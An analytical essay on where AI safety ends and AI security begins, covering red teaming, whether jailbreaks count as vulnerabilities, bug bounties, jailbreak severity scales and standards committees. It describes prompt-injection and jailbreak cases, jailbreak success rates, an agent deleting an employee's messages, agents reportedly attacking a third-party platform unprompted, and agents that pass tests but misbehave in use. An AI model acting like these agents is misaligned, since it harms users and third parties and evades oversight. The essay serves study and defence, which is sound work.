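Confusion over the words "safety" and "security" is older than modern AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how people used them in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications. It found inconsistent and overlapping meanings across the sectors, and proposed a common scheme for showing which meaning was in use.

Qi and colleagues argue that AI safety and AI security also developed somewhat separately, citing American research funding. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", which the Pentagon's DARPA funded through a different programme. Qi and colleagues also searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. The funding rules are good evidence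 of a division, but the word count is weaker evidence because a report can describe attacks without using the word "security".

Their main recommendation is that those who manage AI risk should state explicitly that the work includes both accidents and attacks, whatever people call it. Otherwise a researcher might ask for "AI safety" rules and assume they cover attacks, while an official used to the nuclear distinction leaves attacks out. Medical devices show that this can happen. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks under federal rules, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made it a legal requirement.

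Joint management would not remove every conflict. Training a model to resist hostile inputs can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. For a hospital's image classifier, a security team and a safety team would probably disagree about how much accuracy to give up for that resistance.

Several organisations have since tried to cover both safety and security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and treats security as part of it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats the two as complementary parts of one risk framework. It describes safety as keeping a system's behaviour aligned with human values and ethics, a definition many safety engineers would dispute. According to the agenda for the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems*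 (2026), the National Science Foundation had the Academies hold a meeting in April 2026 on research priorities for securing AI. The foundation had once excluded adversaries from its safety programme.

The call for joint treatment has found support, but these documents differ on how the two fields fit together. They also describe organisations' plans, which are poor evidence that safety and security staff now work together.

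### Hard cases

The table applies each test to five cases, taking the tests as literally as possible.

| Case | By intent | By direction | By property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a road sign, and a self-driving car misreads it | Security | Both: the world misleads the car, and the car endangers people | Both: integrity of what the car perceives, and freedom from injury |
| A planted instruction makes an agent delete its user's files | Security | Depends on whether the files are part of the system | Security: integrity and availability |
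| A user gets a model to help with fraud | Security | Safety | Safety, and also security if the user defeated a guardrail |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security | Security: confidentiality |
| A model attacks a third party though no human told it to | No clear answer | Safety for the developer, security for the victim | Security for the victim, and safety if people come to harm |

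Labeling a problem as safety or security may tell an engineer little about how to fix it. A car could misread a road sign because snow hides part of it or because a vandal has altered it, and a rule that slows the car whenever the sign disagrees with the car's map helps in both cases. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) likewise argues that whether a rule for AI agents is a safety or a security requirement depends on the source of risk one has in mind, not on how the rule is written.

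Rescorla describes a real incident in which an AI agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. Rescorla classes this as a safety issue, since nobody was malicious, but would class it as a security issue if an outsider had planted an instruction to delete the messages. The best current defence in both cases is to assume that the agent will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The cause still matters afterwards, because a company that finds a planted instruction also has to look for whoever planted it.

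Misuse exposes a gap in Lin and colleagues' definitions. They count deliberate misuse as security, but define security as resistance to attacks on the AI system itself. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive sales email and uses it to defraud pensioners has not attacked the model, which worked exactly as its developer intended. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they cite as an example of broader usage, counts malicious use as a safety matter. (If the user had to get around a guardrail first, there is a further dispute about whether that counts as a vulnerability.)

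Companies may also have a financial interest in how others classify misuse. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that an American company that released a model without guardrails could be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and users had bypassed its guardrails, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company's lawyers would then have good reason to describe the incident as an attack.

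**Stolen weights** are the easiest case to classify, and the one where security engineers have the strongest claim. Under all three tests, the theft is only a security problem until somebody runs the stolen model. If the thief removes the model's guardrails and uses it to hurt people, the theft also becomes a safety problem for everyone else.

#### An attack without a human attacker

The last case was hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues would presumably call such an attack a safety failure, because they list misaligned objectives among the unintended causes of harm. The adversaries in their account of security are all people or groups of people: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

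But whether an attack is "unintended" depends on whose intentions count. Although the developer did not intend the attack, the model may have chosen a target, made a plan and tried another route when the first one failed. The attack would look like any other intrusion to the victim's security staff, who would have to respond before anyone knew whether a person was behind it.

Older definitions don't settle the matter either. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) distinguishes security from safety by the presence of an intelligent and purposefully malicious adversary who can act outside the limits the designers considered. A capable model could be intelligent and act outside those limits without malice. Whether it acted purposefully is a question for philosophers of mind, and a poor basis for deciding which team should respond to an incident.

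Singhal would reject the idea that the model is an adversary. In this view, people produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. A model that "goes rogue" has crossed a line that people drew, in a situation they did not foresee, so responsibility should be traced back to them. That could help a court decide who should pay, but it doesn't help the victim choose a defence, because the attack is just as adaptive whoever is responsible.

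A better test is probably whether the source of the harm adapts to the defences. Security engineers plan for the worst case because attackers look for the weakest point, and an attacker with no ill will would do the same. A model trying to finish a task might well search for the one unprotected server, whereas snow covers road signs regardless of which ones a car reads worst. By this test, the unprompted attack calls for security methods even if a failure of alignment caused it. But a model's tendency to adapt may vary from task to task, so engineers would often have to find out how it behaves before they knew which methods to use.

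### Security of AI, with AI and from AI

In *AI Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (November 2026) divided the subject into security *of* AI, security *with* AI and security *from* AI. He had just attended an AI security conference in San Francisco that had good talks on all three, and he urged researchers to know which one they were working on.

The post is a few sentences long and doesn't define the terms. The most natural reading is that security of AI means protecting models and their data, as in the case of the stolen weights. Security with AI means using AI as a security tool, for example to find flaws in software before criminals do. Security from AI means protecting people and systems against what AI does, which would include the unprompted attack and probably the fraud. (None of these is quite the same as national security, which governments sometimes also mean by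 "AI security".)

Under the direction test, "security from AI" counts as safety because it protects the world from the system. The phrase therefore extends the security field over work that others call AI safety, which looks like what Gieryn called expansion. But a short blog post that doesn't mention any rival field is weak evidence of boundary-work, and Schneier may only have been sorting conference talks.

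The technical literature offers stronger evidence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) introduces the "agentic insider threat", an agent that acts against people's intentions because of goals it picked up in training. It compares this agent to an employee who passes every security check but has absorbed a subtly wrong idea of what the organisation wants. The survey acknowledges that this threat is an alignment failure with no external adversary, but includes it in a security taxonomy and argues that the security burden should shift from tests before release to continuous monitoring during use.

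This is very close to the process Abbott described, in which a group redefines a problem so that its own methods become the treatment. The survey's argument for the change is also weaker than it seems. The survey says that no test before release can detect such an agent, but this follows from its definition of the agent as one that behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves only in use. The definition doesn't show how common such agents are, or whether researchers could detect them by examining a model's internal workings.

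*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists reward hacking, one of the original alignment problems, among the threats to agents, but treats it as relevant to security only where rewards, feedback or similar signals can be manipulated or exploited.

Safety engineers, in turn, treat security as part of safety. Khlaaf argues that a threat is one type of hazard, so methods for managing safety risks can often incorporate threat models when harm is the main concern. Khlaaf still sees a use for threat modelling, because attackers can manipulate a model into causing harm.

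The best argument for security from AI is that security engineers already have methods that should help against a misbehaving agent. They have long defended networks against worms, programs that spread from one computer to another with nobody directing each step, and they know how to limit access, watch for intruders and recover afterwards. These methods would not explain why the agent misbehaved or how to train one that wouldn't, and the victim of an attack can do nothing about the agent's training or the cause of its behavior.

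### Is overlap a problem?

One answer is that overlap between safety and security is harmless as long as someone is responsible for each task. For the agent that deletes files, the tasks are restricting its permissions, training it to ignore instructions it finds in documents, keeping backups, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a company assigns all four, it makes little difference whether the staff call them safety or security. Two teams looking for the same kind of flaw may even find more of them than a single team would.

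Zhao describes a more formal arrangement proposed by Johnson and Kelly, who work on assurance for complex systems. Safety and security groups would work relatively independently, because they differ in their processes, language and professional philosophy, but would exchange specific information at planned points. In Abbott's terms, this is a division of labour.

People draw up the list of tasks from their definitions of safety and security, so a necessary task can be missing even when every task on the list has an owner. Zhao gives the example of a safety case for a self-driving car, which claims that engineers have dealt with every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker who installed a tampered software update could make that claim false. If reviewers treat this as a "safety issue", they may check the list of hazards thoroughly but never ask how the company protects its updates.

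The same thing could easily happen with the unprompted attack. The developer's alignment team might study why the model attacked while its security team closed the gap that let the model out. Unless somebody had thought of it beforehand, neither team would have the job of warning the victim.

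## Who decides what red teaming is and whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability?

In practice, AI companies now largely determine what "red teaming" and "vulnerability" cover, through their test programmes and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). They borrowed both terms from security engineers, some of whom think the companies use "red teaming" too loosely. Some safety researchers think the companies use "vulnerability" too narrowly.

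### Two kinds of red team

In security, a red team plays the part of an attacker against an organisation. It has a goal, such as reaching the payroll system, and may use any route the client permits, including a guessed password or a forgotten server. It then reports whether it succeeded and what weaknesses it found along the way. The practice grew out of military war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that a red team should also examine how an organisation governs itself and question a design's assumptions from the earliest stage.

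In AI, red teaming usually means trying to get a model to produce something it shouldn't. *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2023 contest of this kind at the hacker convention DEF CON. Contestants probed the guardrails that stop chatbots from writing racist propaganda or explaining how to make illegal drugs, and they didn't have to break into any systems to do it.

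A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", including harmful outputs and undesirable behaviour. RockCyber, a security consultancy, emphasises "vulnerabilities" and takes the word to mean conditions an adversary could exploit, not outputs somebody finds distasteful. The order's wording supports a looser reading that includes such outputs at least as well.

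Anthropic used "red teaming" in both senses within a few weeks in 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentioned that outside experts were continuing to red-team the company's model Claude Fable 5, meaning that they were looking for jailbreaks. In July, Anthropic listed red teaming, along with hacking and penetration testing, among the activities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, because the same help would be useful to criminals. A security red team therefore couldn't count on the model for its ordinary work.

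### The DEF CON criticism

*AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (Axios, February 2025) reported that DEF CON's organisers had criticised AI red teaming in the *DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, which they compiled with the University of Chicago. The criticism appears in a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Sven Cattell, who leads the convention's AI Village, wrote much of the chapter.

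In the DEF CON chapter, Cattell distinguishes evaluations, which check for known problems, from red teams, which look for unknown ones. Cattell writes that for AI models, "red team" had come to mean "evaluate". A company runs a set of tests, some automated, and reports the results. No company can test every input, so a small team will always miss some use or edge case.

The chapter's more basic complaint is that developers haven't properly written down what their models are supposed to do, so testers can't always tell a flaw from intended behavior. Cattell wants developers to first state the uses and restrictions they intend, then continuously accept reports of flaws from outsiders, as software companies do. A report would need statistical proof that a safeguard is too easy to break in a situation it was meant to cover.

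Nearly 500 people took part in a red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in 2024, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in bounties. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the exercise less flashy and more procedural than the previous year's. The exercise is decent evidence that newcomers can find useful flaws, but it doesn't show that any model became safer.

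The chapter's title is much harsher than its recommendations, which keep red teaming as one kind of test among several. Cattell drew a sharper boundary in a 2024 talk. According to the abstract in tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, a new wave of "AI red teamers" did not know the history or purpose of red teaming. Some were protecting brands by making it harder for models to say bad things and others were testing for bias, but Cattell considered neither to be red teaming.

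This is monopolization in Gieryn's sense. But Cattell also wrote in the *Almanack* that the wider security community does not understand AI security, where the aim is to make any break difficult and short-lived, because preventing every break is unrealistic. Defending security's territory was therefore probably not Cattell's only aim.

The observation that red teaming now means evaluation has held up well. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, collects attacks from public red-teaming competitions and uses them in its benchmarks. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

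Such figures let people compare models, which a security red team's report on one organisation cannot do. They also make safeguards look stronger than they would be against someone persistent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 = 51 percent for the first model

1 − (1 − 0.057)^50 = 95 percent for the second

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers ban suspicious accounts, so these numbers give only a rough idea of how quickly small risks add up.

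### CISA's claim

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of US critical infrastructure, wanted to put AI red teaming under an existing discipline. *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for 'red-teaming' AI* (Baksh, 2024) dates the agency's post on the subject to 26 November 2024. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA officials Spring and Bawa described AI red teaming as part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which they said must itself be part of the same process for software.

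They answered three reasons for treating AI as special:

- **Safety.** Ordinary software can kill people too. In 1986 a flaw in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths.
- **Unexpected inputs.** The designers of automatic brakes already have to plan for slick roads and sudden pedestrians.
- **Unpredictability.** The Therac-25 flaw was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are often hard to reproduce.

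If Spring and Bawa are right, the experts on AI testing are the people who have tested software for four decades, and the newcomers should "avoid reinventing the wheel". Abbott would see this as an established group extending its jurisdiction over a new task. CISA also had services to offer and was already receiving requests to test language models. CISA's definition would be awkward for Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, because it limits red teaming to evaluation by third parties and all five have their own AI red teams, according to the trade newsletter CyberMaterial.

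The safety argument is sound. Security people had to consider injury before modern AI, as shown by the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors killed patients. The argument about unpredictability is weaker. Spring and Bawa support it with Rice's theorem, which proves that no general method can answer a nontrivial question about behavior for every program. But that limits what can be proved and has nothing to do with randomness. Engineers can still prove useful things about particular programs, though rarely about a large neural network. Spring and Bawa concede "tactical" differences between testing AI and testing other software, but those differences include much of what makes testing a model hard.

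The companies have mostly carried on without resolving the question. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in "AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk", as though red teaming and security were separate occupations. Bozdemir's *DEF CON 33* reported that by the 2025 convention the discussion had moved from defining AI red teaming to making it repeatable. Bozdemir works for HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies and has an interest in seeing the question settled, but the report is consistent with what the companies were doing.

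### What makes something a vulnerability?

Security engineers usually expect a vulnerability to have a flaw, a security policy that the flaw lets someone violate, a fix and an identifier. One of Spring and Bawa's examples has all four. In 2021, a change to one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of a machine running the web server NGINX. The flaw was in the code, and the policy was that strangers should not control the server. The developers released a corrected version, and the identifier, CVE-2021-23017, let other companies check whether they had installed it.

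The identifier comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that began in 1999. Vendors assign many of the identifiers for their own products. The catalogue's rules define a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, or by the violation of a security policy.

A jailbreak fits this pattern badly:

- **The flaw** is not in any particular line of code. It comes from what the model learned.
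- **The policy** is about content. Someone with an ordinary account gets a forbidden answer, but sees nobody else's data.
- **The fix** is often partial. More training may stop one wording and leave a similar one working.
- **The identifier** would be hard to assign, because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models and stop working after an update.

Jailbreaks are also unreliable. CyberMaterial notes that the same attack on an AI system might work once or 90 times in 100 attempts. A tester therefore has to report how often an attack works, not just that it can.

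#### The argument over jailbreaks

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty in April 2023. Its reason, reproduced in The Verge Today, was that safety issues in models are not individual bugs that it could fix directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from a risk of abuse, which is often inherent in a useful feature. Another argument is that a popular chatbot gives many bad answers, and a security team that had to investigate each one would have less time for leaks of customer data.

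People who consider jailbreaks vulnerabilities can reply that the attacker is deliberately defeating a control the developer built, much like bypassing a login page. If security means enforcing a policy that the owner writes, as Singhal holds, that policy can cover content. Jailbreaks are intermittent, but so are race conditions, and nobody excludes those as vulnerabilities for that reason.

Some jailbreaks can also be patched quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which it said blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

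The strongest argument for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability is that the label brings researchers rights. Under its public bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who look for software vulnerabilities in good faith. It also lets them publish once they have coordinated the timing, and tell other companies about similar flaws. The policy excludes jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that Anthropic's private programme for jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing them without express consent, even after a fix. Researchers outside these programmes may break a company's usage rules just by testing, and cannot be sure that any legal protection applies.

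Anthropic has itself used the word "vulnerability" both ways. In 2025, its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* called a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful topics) "a vulnerability". This may just be loose wording, but the exclusion in the public policy clearly can't rest on the idea that the word never applies to jailbreaks.

A universal jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons seems close enough to a vulnerability to deserve the same treatment. It defeats a deliberately built control, an adversary would want it, and the developer can do something about it. A chatbot's rude answer usually has none of these features. A general rule about "jailbreaks" is a problem because it covers both kinds of case.

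### What the bug bounties pay for

Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* suggested in February 2025 that companies' bug bounty priorities would be among the biggest signals of where they drew the line between safety and security. The table lists rules that three companies published between 2025 and November 2026.

| What the researcher finds | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
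|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that exposes users' data | Security Bug Bounty, up to $100,000 before bonuses | Public bug bounty | AI Vulnerability Reward Program, up to $20,000 before bonuses |
| A universal jailbreak for biological weapons | Private programme, $50,000 | Private programme, up to $25,000 in 2025 | Feedback tools in the product, no bounty |
| An offensive answer | No bounty | An email address for model issues | Feedback tools in the product, no bounty |

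OpenAI pays its highest bounties for security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that ordinary critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT earn up to $30,000, and that only exceptional ones qualify for more. But in 2026 OpenAI also doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak, from $25,000 to $50,000. That is more than it pays for most critical software flaws, whether or not it classes the jailbreak as a vulnerability.

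Google started a separate bug bounty for AI in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that it excludes prompt injections (instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input), jailbreaks and alignment issues. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that one panel judges both security and abuse reports, and that Google pays whichever reward is higher. A researcher therefore doesn't have to decide whether a problem counts as security or abuse, but does have to know whether it is about content.

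In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. The programme covers cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak sensitive information, which is a failure of confidentiality by the traditional definition. Microsoft, by contrast, treated a similar flaw in its Copilot assistant as an ordinary security vulnerability in 2025, with the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

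OpenAI's rules also require such a hijacking to work at least half the time. A threshold excludes flukes, but this one is high given that attackers can try many targets. A planted instruction that worked on one agent in ten would not qualify, yet it could still affect 100 of 1,000 users.

### One report at two companies

Suppose a researcher finds that an oddly phrased request gets a chatbot to write a page of abuse about a religious group. The answer breaks the company's content rules but exposes no data.

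At OpenAI, the report would probably go like this:

1. The researcher sends it to the Security Bug Bounty. The staff see that it gives nobody access to an account or a system, and pass it to the safety team.
2. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, and also general bypasses of content policy with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. The team could make an exception if the flaw led directly to user harm and had a discrete remedy, but one abusive page is unlikely to qualify.
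3. The private programme doesn't want it either, because it has nothing to do with biology. The researcher gets no reward, although two teams may have read the report.

Google's AI bounty directs researchers to the product's feedback tools. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could give the answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track what happened next. The alternative is a legal form that requires the user to explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Google states that submitting the form does not guarantee any action.

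A feedback button is a reasonable way to report a single abusive page. Google can count thousands of similar complaints and train against the pattern, which is probably more useful than a careful reply to each one. The button works badly if the same phrasing also unlocks instructions for a weapon, because the researcher can only flag a particular answer and has nowhere to describe the method. OpenAI could pay $50,000 for that discovery if it accepted the researcher into its private programme and the researcher signed a non-disclosure agreement.

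Other companies can be harder to reach. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but the only response was automated.

### Who grades a jailbreak?

The Amazon report on Fable 5 shows how much can depend on a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

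Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one, but Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also disputed an earlier demonstration by an independent researcher, saying it did not bypass the company's classifiers at all. Anthropic may well have been right both times, but it was judging its own product, it had the most to lose, and there was no agreed standard for anyone else to apply.

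Security engineers rate the severity of software vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, its level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

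That rule makes the scale different from a test of whether someone broke a policy. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale has the form of a security standard, but it measures added danger to the world, which is closer to what safety researchers care about.

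*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks in November 2026. The forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared scale should make it harder for one company to call a jailbreak trivial when another calls it critical, but it would not stop them all from grading leniently.

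Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a public standard, warn every affected developer at once and let researchers publish after a fixed delay. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so the proposal could bring his organization work. But they model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988 and doesn't let vendors suppress a finding indefinitely.

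Parts of such a system already exist. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* describes a separate bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks according to severity and impact. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The centre can contact the developer, but the developer still decides whether to respond.

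## How do standards, laws and industry frameworks divide the work?

International standards bodies mostly assign safety and security to different committees. Recent rules for the most capable AI models tend to cover the two together, as do the developers' own frameworks. Alignment researchers have little formal presence on the committees, but some of their main concerns now appear in law.

### How a committee gets its authority

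The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees of national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI. Each committee has a scope statement that defines what it may write about and, by implication, what other committees should leave to it. Countries join as voting members or as observers. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, who may read drafts and comment but not vote.

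Other organizations also reuse a committee's definitions. NIST, the US standards agency, took the definition of "safe" in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from an ISO/IEC document.

A standard matters most when a law relies on it. In the European Union, regulators presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The company can comply another way, but then it has to show that its method meets the requirement. The people who write the standard therefore help decide what the law requires in practice.

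The EU changed the timetable of its AI Act partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the delay among the reasons complying had become harder than expected. Obligations on high-risk AI will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems built into products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards before the requirements took effect.

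### Who holds what at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, which has one subcommittee for AI and another for security. A separate IEC subcommittee handles functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly.

| Committee | Subject | Best-known standard | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Artificial intelligence | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation | Terminology, data quality, bias, testing, impact assessment |
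| SC 27 | Information security, cybersecurity and privacy | ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security | ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems |
| SC 65A | Industrial control systems, including functional safety | IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems | Functional safety of AI, jointly with SC 42 |

SC 42 has the broadest formal claim. ISO's scope statement for the committee makes it the "focus and proponent" of JTC 1's work on AI and gives it the job of guiding other committees that develop AI applications. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 voting countries and more than 800 experts.

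But some AI standards belong to SC 27, the security committee, rather than SC 42. SC 27 is almost 30 years older and has over 2,000 registered experts, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists AI security among the areas it has expanded into. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, shows that SC 27's standard on threats to AI systems was published on 14 October 2026. ISO's summary, quoted in the guide *ISO/IEC 27090*, lists data poisoning and model theft as threats and adds that established cybersecurity practices remain essential. That advice is good, and it is also a good reason for the security committee to own the standard.

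SC 65A writes general rules on functional safety for committees in particular industries to build on, a role that iTeh's *SC 65A* describes as its "horizontal safety function". The rules cover safety-related software, so an AI model inside a safety system falls within the scope of both SC 65A and SC 42.

The two committees dealt with this overlap by forming a joint working group. Experts from both write the text, and both committees vote on it. SC 42 has only what its business plan calls an "enhanced liaison" with SC 27. In Abbott's terms, the joint group is a division of labour, while the liaison is closer to an advisory role. SC 27 does form joint groups on other subjects, including biometrics, blockchain and connected vehicles, so a general practice of avoiding them doesn't explain the lack of one for AI. But SC 27 may not have needed a partner to write a standard about attacks.

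SC 42's liaisons include consumer groups, trade unions and the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers, but no organisation devoted mainly to alignment. Individual alignment researchers may take part through their national bodies. The committee's timetable is also much slower than many of these researchers would accept. In 2025, one of its working groups listed a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead.

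### What functional safety lets AI do

SC 42 and SC 65A first worked together on the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The report keeps IEC 61508's traditional definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and counts only injury and damage to health, property or the environment as harm.

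TR 5469 also separates two meanings of "risk" that people often confuse when discussing AI. In functional safety, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In organisational management, risk is the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad, on an organisation's objectives. A company that has "managed its AI risk" in the second sense may have protected its reputation or sales without making anyone safer. The report uses only the functional safety definition.

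Its method sorts each use of AI by how much the safety function depends on the AI, and by whether engineers have methods for assuring that kind of AI. Suppose a factory wants an AI-controlled camera to stop a press whenever a worker's hand is underneath. The AI would make the safety decision itself, which is the most demanding level of use. There are three possibilities:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI, so the engineers follow them.
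- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of the problem, but extra testing and other measures can cover the rest.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

Deep learning models are more likely to fall into the last two classes. For Class III, TR 5469 offers no way to justify the camera. The factory could still use the same model elsewhere if engineers isolated it, for example in a sandbox, so that it couldn't affect the safety function.

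This largely agrees with Khlaaf, who seems to think that nobody should rely on general-purpose models for anything critical. It also shows that the committees have taken on little of the alignment researchers' work. IEC 61508 reduces risk in three steps, in order of priority: designing the system to be safe in itself, adding guards and protective devices, and informing the users. TR 5469 covers only the second step, while training a model to behave well would presumably belong to the first.

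A technical report gives information but sets no requirements, so the committees are now writing a specification, TS 22440, that will set them. The original proposal, BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, promised "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". The document therefore treats attackers as one more thing that can make a system unsafe, much as Khlaaf does.

National bodies classify the project differently. The German standards institute DIN assigns the requirements part to its national committee for functional safety, whereas ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* lists the part with worked examples under SC 42. Voting and comments on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, and SC 42 planned to publish the whole series by about 2028. IEC 61508 is also under revision, and The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards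 Development*.

### Where laws and frameworks put the two words

Four influential documents from the United States and Europe place safety and security in four different relationships.

| Document | What "safety" covers | Where security goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | A separate quality, "secure and resilient" |
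| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Mainly the health and safety of people, and property | A separate requirement for high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Measures that limit the harm a model can do | A separate commitment in the same chapter |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophes, loss of control and deception of the developer | Inside the definition of a "critical safety incident" |

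NIST's voluntary framework comes closest to the committees' arrangement. Its qualities of trustworthy AI include "safe" and "secure and resilient". A safe system does not endanger people, property or the environment under defined conditions, and a secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability. Resilience covers recovery from unexpected events of any kind, so the security heading includes some accidents as well as attacks. For safety, NIST advises developers to learn from fields such as transport and healthcare.

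#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Robustness covers errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people. Cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how the system is used or what it does, for instance by poisoning its training data. Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction by intent, but the Act calls the accidental half "robustness".

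The Act uses the word "safety" differently, to help determine which AI systems are high-risk. An AI system that is a "safety component" of a product such as a lift counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the term because legislators worried that the old definition could make too many systems high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance, with no bearing on safety, doesn't count.

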